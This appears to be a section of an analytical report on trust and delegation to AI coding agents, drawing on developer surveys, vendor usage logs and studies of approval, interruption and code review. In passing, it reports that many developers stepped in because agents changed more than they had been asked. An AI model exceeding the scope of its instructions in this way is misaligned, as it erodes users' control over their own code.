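On its own, the 2026 question is more informative than the old one because it asks *when* people trust AI. Nearly half of these developers chose the most popular answer, which was that they trust AI when its work is easy to check. That answer has little to do with trust, because an easy check removes most of the uncertainty that makes trust necessary. In the delegation rule, it corresponds to *v* and *d*, the effort and quality of the check. Only one in fifteen developers trusts AI with important decisions.

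The tasks developers use AI for fit this reading. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61 per cent to debug, but only 20 per cent to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Developers can quickly judge code in a familiar area, whereas a mistake in a live system reaches customers before anyone has checked the work. Ardan Labs, a training and consulting firm, points to a similar contrast. About 75 per cent of people rated AI useful for implementing software, where they can compile and test the code, and 35 per cent for communication, where no test exists. We would expect these patterns if the difficulty of checking work limited delegation. But reliability could also be the limit, because live systems are where errors do the most harm and where agents may be less reliable.

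### When firms consider removing the reviewer

Individual developers mostly decide whether to use an agent's work, while firms also decide whether anyone must review it. VentureBeat, a technology news site, has been asking organisations whether they let agents change live systems based on automated tests, without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among organisations that deploy autonomous agents, the proportion allowing some such changes or preparing to within a year fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. The proportion expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

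The 56 per cent includes 24 per cent who were still building towards allowing unreviewed changes. Only 32 per cent already allowed them, and only for particular low-risk agents or changes.

A drop as large as 19 points in one month may not be real. VentureBeat's August sample had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked at organisations that deploy agents. A random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, with a separate group each month. The August group also had more people with the final say over AI purchases (53 per cent, against 44 in July). Plumb points out that this can't fully explain the drop, because the figure also fell among those decision-makers alone, from 88 to 61 per cent.

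The two groups may have differed in other ways, however. Use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 per cent in July to 59 per cent in August, and companies seldom adopt software that fast. The earlier results also fluctuate. Machine Learning Times reported that in June about two-thirds of organisations allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, and one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* found that the share with full trust had nearly tripled a month later, although just as many organisations had seen agents pass the tests and then fail customers. It seems more likely that VentureBeat is surveying different kinds of firm each time than that managers' trust swings from month to month with little relation to agents' performance. The safest conclusion is that firms are divided, and that the July figure was probably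 too high to treat as a baseline.

VentureBeat's figures on failures bear more directly on whether the caution is justified. In August, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations test agents and AI features before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year. Most of these firms therefore have first-hand evidence that passing the tests doesn't guarantee success with customers. But because the figure counts organisations rather than releases, it doesn't show that tests usually fail. A firm that released 47 features in a year, each with a 2 per cent chance of such a failure, would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

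A manager who keeps a human reviewer for that reason may trust the agent as much as it deserves. She doubts how well its work can be checked, so better tests would change her decision but reassurance about the agent would not. Spending plans are weakly consistent with this. 30 per cent of respondents expected human review to be the reliability investment that grows most over the next year, compared with 26 per cent for tools that monitor live systems and 21 per cent for automated evaluation.

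### Would people delegate outside software?

Developers are unusual in that they can often test what an agent gives them, so studies of other work are more informative about trust itself. In 2019 Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan proposed that four things determine whether people want to hand a task to AI: their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. Trust correlated most strongly with people's preferences.

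Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, reached a similar result for agents. They surveyed 289 American adults with experience of AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from travel and personal finance to mental health, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. For the main question, respondents were to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and rate how much of it they would want the system to do, from none (0) to all of it (4).

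Even when people supposed the system was capable, they did not always want to delegate everything. They chose "the entire amount" in 15 per cent of cases and "none" in 16 per cent. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health the lowest, at 1.51.

Trust was the strongest predictor of these answers. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more delegation. Delegation was also higher by 0.20 for each point of wanting the AI to take the lead, by 0.16 among people who had used AI for the same task before, and by 0.07 for each point of expected financial savings. It was 0.08 lower for each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied widely between areas but did not predict delegation once Wheeler and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

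Even taken at face value, the trust effect would explain less than half of the difference in desired delegation between travel and mental health. Average trust in the agent was 0.83 points lower for mental health than for travel. Multiplying that by the estimated trust effect of 0.47 accounts for about 0.39 points of the 0.89-point difference in delegation. This calculation is rough because the estimate describes differences within each area, but it suggests that people who trusted an agent equally with both would still keep more of the emotional work for themselves.

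It is also unclear what the trust rating measures. Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people trusted an agent to complete the task. A respondent could give a low rating because they think agents are bad at diagnosing symptoms, which is a judgement about capability and perhaps a correct one, or because they feel uneasy despite thinking agents are good at it. Each person also gave both ratings minutes apart, so a general mood about AI could have raised or lowered both. The correlation shows that people want to delegate tasks they trust agents to do, but not that raising their trust would be enough to make them delegate more, or that their trust is too low.

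Respondents' comments illustrate the preference for partial control. Wheeler and colleagues sorted 2,156 of them. In 66 per cent, respondents asked for help or collaboration, in 48 per cent they asked the AI to carry out the task, and in 26 per cent they asked for both. One person wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human control than experts thought technically necessary. This gap is one of the better survey-based arguments that trust limits delegation, although workers may also want control because of liability, enjoyment or the wish to keep a skill.

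Respondents to these surveys had to imagine an agent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used a real one. Each student gave five everyday jobs to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students then rated their trust and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting, on scales from 1 to 5.

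| Task | Trust | Wanted approval first | Perceived success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

Students' trust fell sharply when the agent sent an email, though they were using the same agent in the same session as for the other tasks. Pochampally and colleagues argue that the size of the stakes does not explain the drop, because students were relaxed about the assignment check, which the researchers had designed as the highest-stakes task. In that task the agent only reported which file to submit, and the student could check before doing anything. The email, by contrast, went to another person and nobody could take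 it back. All 20 students raised the lack of a confirmation step, including one who acknowledged having told the agent to send the message.

Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret," meaning dissatisfaction with an agent for acting without permission, even when its work is good. Their data only partly support the idea. The email was also rated least successful, so the quality of the writing may account for some of the discomfort. The study is small, and the email differed from the other tasks in several ways.

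The students could still reasonably want to approve the email even if they trusted the agent. Reading a short draft takes perhaps a minute, while an embarrassing message to a professor could take much longer to put right, so the check is worthwhile even if the agent almost always writes well. Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews, so an agent that showed its draft first could satisfy most of them without becoming any more capable.

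The study also shows a weakness in survey questions about trust in AI tools in general. If a student trusts the same agent with a schedule but not with an email, her answer depends on which task comes to mind.

### When people blame "trust"

Developers who say they distrust AI often have a specific complaint about its performance. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey, 66 per cent of those asked about their teams' difficulties said they did not trust the output, and 63 per cent said the tools lacked knowledge of their code, which is a good reason for distrust. In 2025, 66 per cent of respondents were frustrated by solutions that were almost right, and 45 per cent said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. These are problems of reliability and verification. A developer who trusts an agent less after spending an afternoon finding a subtle mistake in its code may now be judging its reliability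 more accurately.

Business surveys further blur the distinction between trust and capability. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026* (2026), a report by the software vendor ChapsVision, describes a "trust and governance gap" as the main barrier to adoption, but the barriers executives named were reliability and hallucinations (43 per cent), security and privacy (42 per cent) and accuracy (40 per cent). ChapsVision attributes the problem to agents that behave unpredictably. If that is right, it would be a mistake to make executives more trusting without making agents more predictable.

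Fortune (2025) reported on a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by the research arm of Harvard Business Review. Forty-three per cent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 per cent restricted them to supervised or less central work. Only 6 per cent fully trusted agents with essential processes from end to end, yet 86 per cent expected their companies to invest more in agents over the next two years. Leaders may expect agents to improve, or they may see enough value in routine work alone to justify the investment.

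Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored that survey. Companies that sell ways of controlling agents benefit when distrust looks like a widespread problem that a product can solve, and when everyone seems to be investing. Stack Overflow also has an interest, since it advertises its archive of technical knowledge as a way to improve AI's performance and people's trust in it, and highlights developers' desire for cited sources. These interests don't make the answers false. But sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline, so the full wording and the full list of answers deserve more weight than the summary.

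The choice of questions also determines which obstacles a survey can find. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey offered six statements about agents, covering accuracy, security, integration, the effort of learning, company rules and cost, but none that let developers say they had no use for an agent. Such reasons may be common when people can give them. *The AI4Agile Practitioners Report 2026* (Wolpers, 2026) surveyed 289 people who manage or coach teams that work in short cycles. Eighty-three per cent used AI, but most spent no more than a tenth of their working time with it because they did not know where it fitted in, a problem that more trust would not solve.

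Self-selection limits all of these surveys, and the direction of the bias is hard to guess. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part. Developers who now take their questions to an agent may have stopped visiting, which would make respondents more sceptical than developers as a whole. But AI enthusiasts may be more willing to answer a long series of questions about it. Even considerable bias would not explain away the sharp rise in agent use, but it could account for a change of a few points in trust.

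What people say about trust is most useful for finding where they hesitate to delegate to agents, such as on live systems, important decisions and messages they can't unsend. To find out whether the hesitation is a mistake, researchers would have to ask people how often they think an agent succeeds at a particular task, compare their estimates with its actual success rate, and ask whether knowing that rate would change their decision.

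## How much freedom do users give coding agents in practice?

Companies that make agents have logs of how people use them, whereas surveys rely on what people report. The most detailed published study of such logs is Anthropic's from February 2026, which introduced the term "deployment overhang". It used logs from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build agents on its models. The Claude Code logs cover whole sessions, but only of one product, which people use mainly for programming. The API logs cover thousands of customers, but only one *tool call* at a time, such as a single file edit or message.

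### Short turns and a long tail

Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a *turn*, which runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The median and nearly every other percentile below the 99th barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that the fall came from new users changing the mix of sessions and from people returning from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

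Experienced users more often let the agent act without approving each step. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among users with around 10 sessions.

Some turns are short because the agent stops to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of its stops and asked for approval for an action in 11 per cent.

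Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls on its public API, almost half of them in software engineering. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop, and 0.8 per cent (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer, though some of these may have been simulations. People were involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, perhaps because approving hundreds of steps one by one is impractical.

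Claude made these classifications. Anthropic's staff checked them and found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates of that involvement as upper bounds. But customers may review an agent's work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

### The argument for an overhang

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, even as new models came out. Anthropic reasons that they would have jumped with each release if autonomy depended only on capability, so something else must have contributed, such as growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product. It also infers that existing models were capable of more than people had been letting them do.

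The second piece of evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only one in 1,000 Claude Code turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

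That last comparison is weak evidence, because METR's horizons measure how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person gets through five hours' worth of work in about 42 minutes, so the longest turns may already involve the longest tasks the model can handle. A median of 45 seconds isn't evidence of distrust either. If the programmer at the online shop asks where her software sets the tax rate, the agent can answer in seconds, however much she trusts it.

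The doubled success rate suggests that the agent was making fewer mistakes, which may be why Anthropic's staff intervened less. If so, the agent's freedom grew along with its performance, as it should when trust is appropriate. To show an overhang, Anthropic would need evidence that its staff could have intervened even less without getting worse results.

Smooth growth is a better argument, but a sudden gain in capability can also produce a gradual rise in use, because users switch models at different times and may need weeks to discover what a new one can do. That delay would be a kind of overhang, but it would close by itself as people try the model. The trend also concerns only one turn in a thousand, so a small group of enthusiasts could have produced it even if no one else changed how they worked.

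The rise in auto-approve with experience could also arise because people who dislike a tool stop using it. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the tool, auto-approve rises from 20 to 40 per cent of the remaining users although nobody has changed their behaviour. Anthropic (2026) warns of this survivorship bias in a separate report on its chat product. Conversations were more often successful among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, by about four percentage points after adjusting for task, model and country, but the report could not account for users who had left. These longer-term users were also less likely to hand over a task with a bare instruction, so experience does not lead to more delegation in every product.

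The people who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have averaged about five sessions a day, including weekends, to reach 750 by publication. Some of the rise may also come from people discovering the setting that turns off approval requests, since Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

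The February evidence makes an overhang plausible but doesn't measure it. To test for one directly, researchers could randomly assign some users to give their agents more autonomy on the same kinds of work, then check whether the results got worse.

### Less approval, more interruption

Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often. A user who approves every action can object by refusing the next one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With auto-approve on, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent partway through. Anthropic therefore interprets the two trends as a change in supervision, from checking each step to watching and stepping in. It adds that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

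The same numbers are compatible with complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Suppose one turn in ten goes wrong. An attentive user stops 72 per cent of the bad turns and 2 per cent of the good ones. An inattentive user interrupts out of impatience and stops 9 per cent of each. Both interrupt 9 per cent of all turns, but the inattentive user lets 91 per cent of the bad ones through.

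Users often seem to interrupt agents for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the user already had enough help to go on alone.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they turn on auto-approve, and to know which turns contained errors, including turns that nobody interrupted. If only the style of supervision has changed, users should catch about the same share of serious errors as before. If users have become complacent, that share should fall as the agent's successes accumulate, even while interruptions rise. Researchers could plant a known number of errors and use later bug fixes to find some of the real ones that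 users missed.

Step-by-step approval seems to have been a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Users who stop approving each step but still review plans may therefore lose little oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes that those who watch an agent's output and interrupt it review approval requests less closely. That would fit a change in how users supervise agents, but the hypothesis has yet to be tested.

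*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in projects with no agent activity. Without this comparison group, the change would have looked like complacency. Awan instead attributes it to wider trends in software development. Testing improved slightly where agents had arrived. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because developers in the second group may have used AI tools that left no trace in their projects, so AI could still be behind the wider trend.

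### What users keep for themselves

Running time is a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made them in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as done. The agent made about 80 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

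A typical session had about four turns, and the agent took around ten actions per user prompt. It took about eight actions per turn when users made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions.

By spring 2026, users were letting coding agents make most of the decisions about how to do the work. Greater trust would not necessarily lead users to let agents decide what the work should achieve as well, because some of those choices, such as how to treat tax on bundled goods, are the shop's to make.

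Claude did more work per instruction for users who knew the subject. Anthropic had Claude rate users' expertise in the task at hand rather than their coding skill, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and an expert's to 12. Much of that gap arose because novices and experts brought different work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9 per cent to the number of actions per prompt, or about 41 per cent in all.

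Experts also did better. A session counted as a *verified success* only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions rated novice met this standard 15 per cent of the time, and those rated intermediate or higher did so 28 to 33 per cent of the time. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

A user who knows the subject can raise both *p*, the chance of success in the delegation rule, by giving better instructions, and *d*, the share of failures caught, by recognizing wrong answers. An expert can therefore sensibly delegate more than a novice without being more trusting by temperament. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Claude judged expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a user may look more expert when a session goes well.

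Users also changed what they delegated. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while the share spent deploying, configuring and otherwise operating software rose from 14 to 21 per cent. The estimated market value of the average session rose by 27 per cent. The study excludes sessions in which a program rather than a person instructs the agent, so it misses much of the use in which agents have the most freedom.

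### The same models in different hands

People give the same model different amounts of freedom for the same job, which would be unexpected if capability set the limit. In its June 2026 Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic rated the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5 and compared Claude Code with the company's chat and office products. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it arose because people delegated more when doing the same tasks. The median blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office products and one prompt in Claude Code.

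When Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet models, the gap shrank to 0.26 points. The product therefore seems to matter more than the model. Claude Code may attract people who are more willing to delegate. It can also read a user's files without anyone pasting them into a chat, which reduces the need for long instructions and repeated corrections.

Differences between groups of users are even larger in OpenAI's logs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's staff with outside users of Codex, the company's agent for coding and other work, as of June 2026.

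| | Individual accounts | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active ChatGPT or Codex users who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used saved instructions ("skills") that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that model capability alone is unlikely to explain such differences in adoption. They point to access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for reviewing the output. OpenAI's staff also pay nothing for extra use and learn from colleagues who build the models. In departments that had been slow to adopt Codex, such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output rose from roughly 20 to 75 per cent within about a month in spring 2026, during a company-wide effort that included training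 sessions.

This is stronger evidence of unused capability than the length of turns, but it doesn't show that trust was the cause. Training may have made staff more trusting, or it may have cut the time they needed to instruct an agent and check its work. It's also unclear how much of the extra use was worthwhile, because the study measures the volume of output and not its quality. Personal habit does play some part. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that the autonomy developers gave agents varied much more between people than between activities, whereas differences in risk or reliability between activities should have produced the opposite pattern.

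Outside users were catching up in the size of the jobs they requested. In December 2025, 35.4 per cent of individual Codex users sent at least one request that a classifier estimated would take an experienced person an hour or more, and 2.1 per cent sent one estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, those shares had risen to 70.2 and 25.6 per cent. A user needs only one large request a month to be counted, so frequent users are more likely to be included, and the figures don't show whether the agent succeeded. Even so, the share of users requesting eight-hour jobs grew twelvefold in five months, which is hard to reconcile with a strong reluctance to delegate.

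Where people delegate most to agents, they lack the time to check the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor agents instead.

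### What outsiders can see

Public code gives researchers a partial check on the vendors' figures. Developers usually propose a change to shared code through a *pull request*, which others can discuss before accepting it. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents opened over 40 per cent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 per cent in March. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Nadi, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's own agent and found that people did not intervene in 58 per cent of them. When people did intervene, they typically did so twice. The 58 per cent does not measure trust, because it could include both requests that a developer accepted at once and requests that everybody ignored.

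*SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of about 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, matches each conversation with the code that the developer later saved. The share of sessions in which agents wrote at least 99 per cent of that code rose from 18.3 per cent in February 2026 to 52.6 per cent by early September. But users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7 per cent of the Claude Code turns analysed. Including interruptions raises that figure only to 50.2 per cent, so most supervision in these sessions took place after the agent had stopped, and Anthropic's interruption rate would not count it. Agents asked for clarification in just 3.4 per cent of turns, so these requests seem to limit agents' autonomy less than they did in Anthropic's study, although the two studies define them differently.

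Users probably gave agents too much freedom in some cases. In *SWE-chat*, sessions in which agents wrote nearly all the code introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per thousand lines as sessions in which people wrote all of it. Differences between the projects may explain some of this gap, since a developer may care less about security in a weekend experiment.

It is now harder to tell from session logs how many people choose to auto-approve, because a user who doesn't approve each step may have decided to trust the agent or may just have kept the default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automatic check reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Before the change, 25 per cent of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

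Vendors hold most of the evidence on private work, and they earn more when agents run for longer. Their own models classify the sessions, and privacy rules keep even their researchers from reading the transcripts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. They have published some unflattering results, including the 97 per cent approval rate, but their logs generally end with the session and don't show whether the code later failed. Public projects show what happened to the code, but only for developers who work in the open. Anthropic could combine the two kinds of evidence, because it switched individuals and small teams to auto mode before large companies. Comparing later defects in the two groups' code, before and after each switch, would come close to the missing test of whether more autonomy makes the results worse.

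## Why do developers hold work back, and how well do they check the rest?

In August and September 2026, researchers at North Carolina State University and the University of Oklahoma asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they keep some work for themselves, which usage logs don't show. The main reasons reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* were time and learning. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents worked without an agent when doing the job themselves would be faster or easier, 51 per cent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 38 per cent when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the job itself.

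### What would change their minds

We can judge whether a reason for holding work back reflects a lack of trust by asking whether a corrected belief, a better agent or a better check would remove it. The effort of guiding and correcting an agent is mainly a reliability problem, because an agent that understood the job the first time would need less correction. Respondents' reasons for intervening support this. Sixty-five per cent had stepped in while an agent was working because it misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had asked.

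Wanting to learn doesn't depend on how well the agent performs, so none of the three remedies would remove it. But it may help with verification later, because a programmer who wrote the tax code herself can judge an agent's next change to it more quickly.

"Faster or easier" is the hardest reason to classify. It is sometimes true, as with a ten-minute fix, but on a longer job it is only an estimate. Mistaken estimates could account for some of the 59 per cent, but the survey can't show how much because nobody timed the work.

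The researchers also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. Of the 175 who gave usable answers, 66 per cent wanted more reliable agents, and more than half wanted limits on what agents can do, a clearer view of their work or ways to undo it. These developers were asking for changes to the agents rather than reassurance about the current ones. But everyone in the sample already used agents, and distrust may matter more among developers who don't.

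Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, deliberately set trust aside. They treat it as a question of whether AI *can* do a task, and they wanted to know which tasks developers think it *should* do. They asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work, and sorted 1,535 written responses into five levels of autonomy:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
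3. AI does the work, but nothing takes effect until the developer signs off.
4. AI decides and acts unless the developer vetoes it.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Most developers accepted AI that produces work under their oversight. They were less likely to let it act for them on tasks they felt accountable for. They were also less likely to let it make decisions on tasks they enjoyed and identified with, but more willing to do so on mentally demanding tasks.

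Someone with accurate beliefs about an agent could have all of these preferences. Accountability makes a missed failure worse for the developer, and demanding work takes more effort to do by hand. The delegation rule doesn't account for enjoyment. Much of the caution at Microsoft would therefore probably remain even if developers knew exactly what agents can do. How much distrust adds is unclear, because Choudhuri and colleagues left it out of their analysis. They also inferred each level from what people wrote, and discarded 412 otherwise valid responses that contained too little information to classify.

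### Does autonomy follow the risk?

If developers matched autonomy to risk, they would give agents much more freedom on some kinds of work than on others. In the survey, 203 developers rated how independently their agents worked on each of 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Ratings of 4 or 5 were most common for testing (53 per cent) and documentation (51 per cent), and least common for planning (34 per cent) and security and compliance (39 per cent).

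That order is sensible, but ratings typically differed about 3.6 times as much between two developers as between two activities. Consistent differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1 per cent. The other 70.3 per cent includes each developer's choices for particular activities, unmeasured influences and measurement error.

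Autonomy seems to follow the developer's habits more than the task's risk. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than when people say what they would accept. This may be why tasks made more difference in the Microsoft survey. Many agents also apply one set of permissions to a whole session or project, so matching autonomy to each task takes extra effort.

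But tasks within the same activity can carry different risks. Changing the sales report and changing the invoices both count as writing code, though a missed failure in the invoices costs ten times as much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found developers making this distinction in interviews with 17 experienced agent users. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. A survey that averages over all coding would miss that difference, or would make it look like a difference between people if one of them mostly builds prototypes.

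Developers may also differ in how well they have prepared to delegate. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervise. They expanded the engineer Thomas Sheridan's framework for overseeing autopilots and industrial robots from five stages to seven. One new stage is updating "assets", such as reusable guidance for the agent. In the delegation rule, good guidance lowers *c*, the cost of instructing the agent, on every later job. A developer who has already written such guidance may reasonably delegate more of every kind of work than a colleague who has not, even if they trust the agent equally.

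In the same survey, the 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action covered. Developers who granted agents more autonomy did not compensate with extra safeguards. Although 65 per cent of respondents wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, their working habits seem to follow that preference only loosely.

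### How closely do they look?

Developers who use agents have to check both the code an agent writes and what it does along the way, such as running a command or opening a file. They can read the code at any time, but the agent's other actions may leave no trace in it. For example, an agent could read a file of passwords and still write correct code for calculating tax.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of everyone else, a difference small enough to be chance. This measure is loose, because often approving a single harmless type of action this way is enough to count. Thirty-six per cent often approved access to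 the internet or outside services without close review, while 21 per cent did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, which is harder to defend.

Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were more careful about some dangerous actions, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Knowing about the dangers was not associated with the same care. Of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none.

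The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Careless approval could also produce the gap by causing more incidents for people to notice. Only 46 respondents were unaware of any incident, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents makes them more careful.

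Half of the respondents said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents produce. These answers suggest that developers often check code less thoroughly than they would like because checking takes too much time.

These findings are self-reported, and respondents may mean different things by a "careful" review. The survey also can't establish cause and effect. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions, after removing duplicates, failed attention checks and 251 that respondents had completed suspiciously fast. Such screening is reasonable because bots can fill in questionnaires, but it probably removed some honest answers too. The main patterns were in the same direction among people recruited through social media and referrals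 and among those recruited through Prolific, a paid survey platform.

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues describe what review consists of when time is short. Developers used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it went on to do.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working with something unfamiliar.

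Dhanorkar and colleagues see these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the first three can be worthwhile, since a skim takes little time and good tests catch a lot. The last is the most troubling because the check is weakest where the developer knows least. One interviewee shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A review like that takes time but may not catch much, so it adds to *v* in the delegation rule and may do little for *d*.

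The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft. The participants mostly gave agents small tasks and rarely watched them work. A year later, 57 per cent of those in the larger survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Longer jobs may give people more reason to watch, or people may say they watch more than they do.

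Park and colleagues also found, from discussions on Reddit, that developers were moving effort away from the final review. Some put more work into planning, and some had other agents do part of the supervision. Poor review at the end may therefore matter less for a developer who planned well. But one of the main demands developers discussed was maintaining an understanding of what the agent had done, which a plan can't fully provide.

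### What gets accepted

Public code shows what developers did, which may differ from what they say. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) analysed 9,427 pull requests by coding agents, of which developers had accepted 6,819. They compared the most active fifth of developers in their sample, whom they call *core*, with the rest, whom they call *peripheral*. The data end in August 2025, when these agents were new.

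On average across the two groups, developers made no changes of their own to 74.1 per cent of the requests they accepted. Core developers changed 28.3 per cent of the requests they accepted, and the other group changed 23.5 per cent. Fewer than a quarter of the accepted requests had any review comments.

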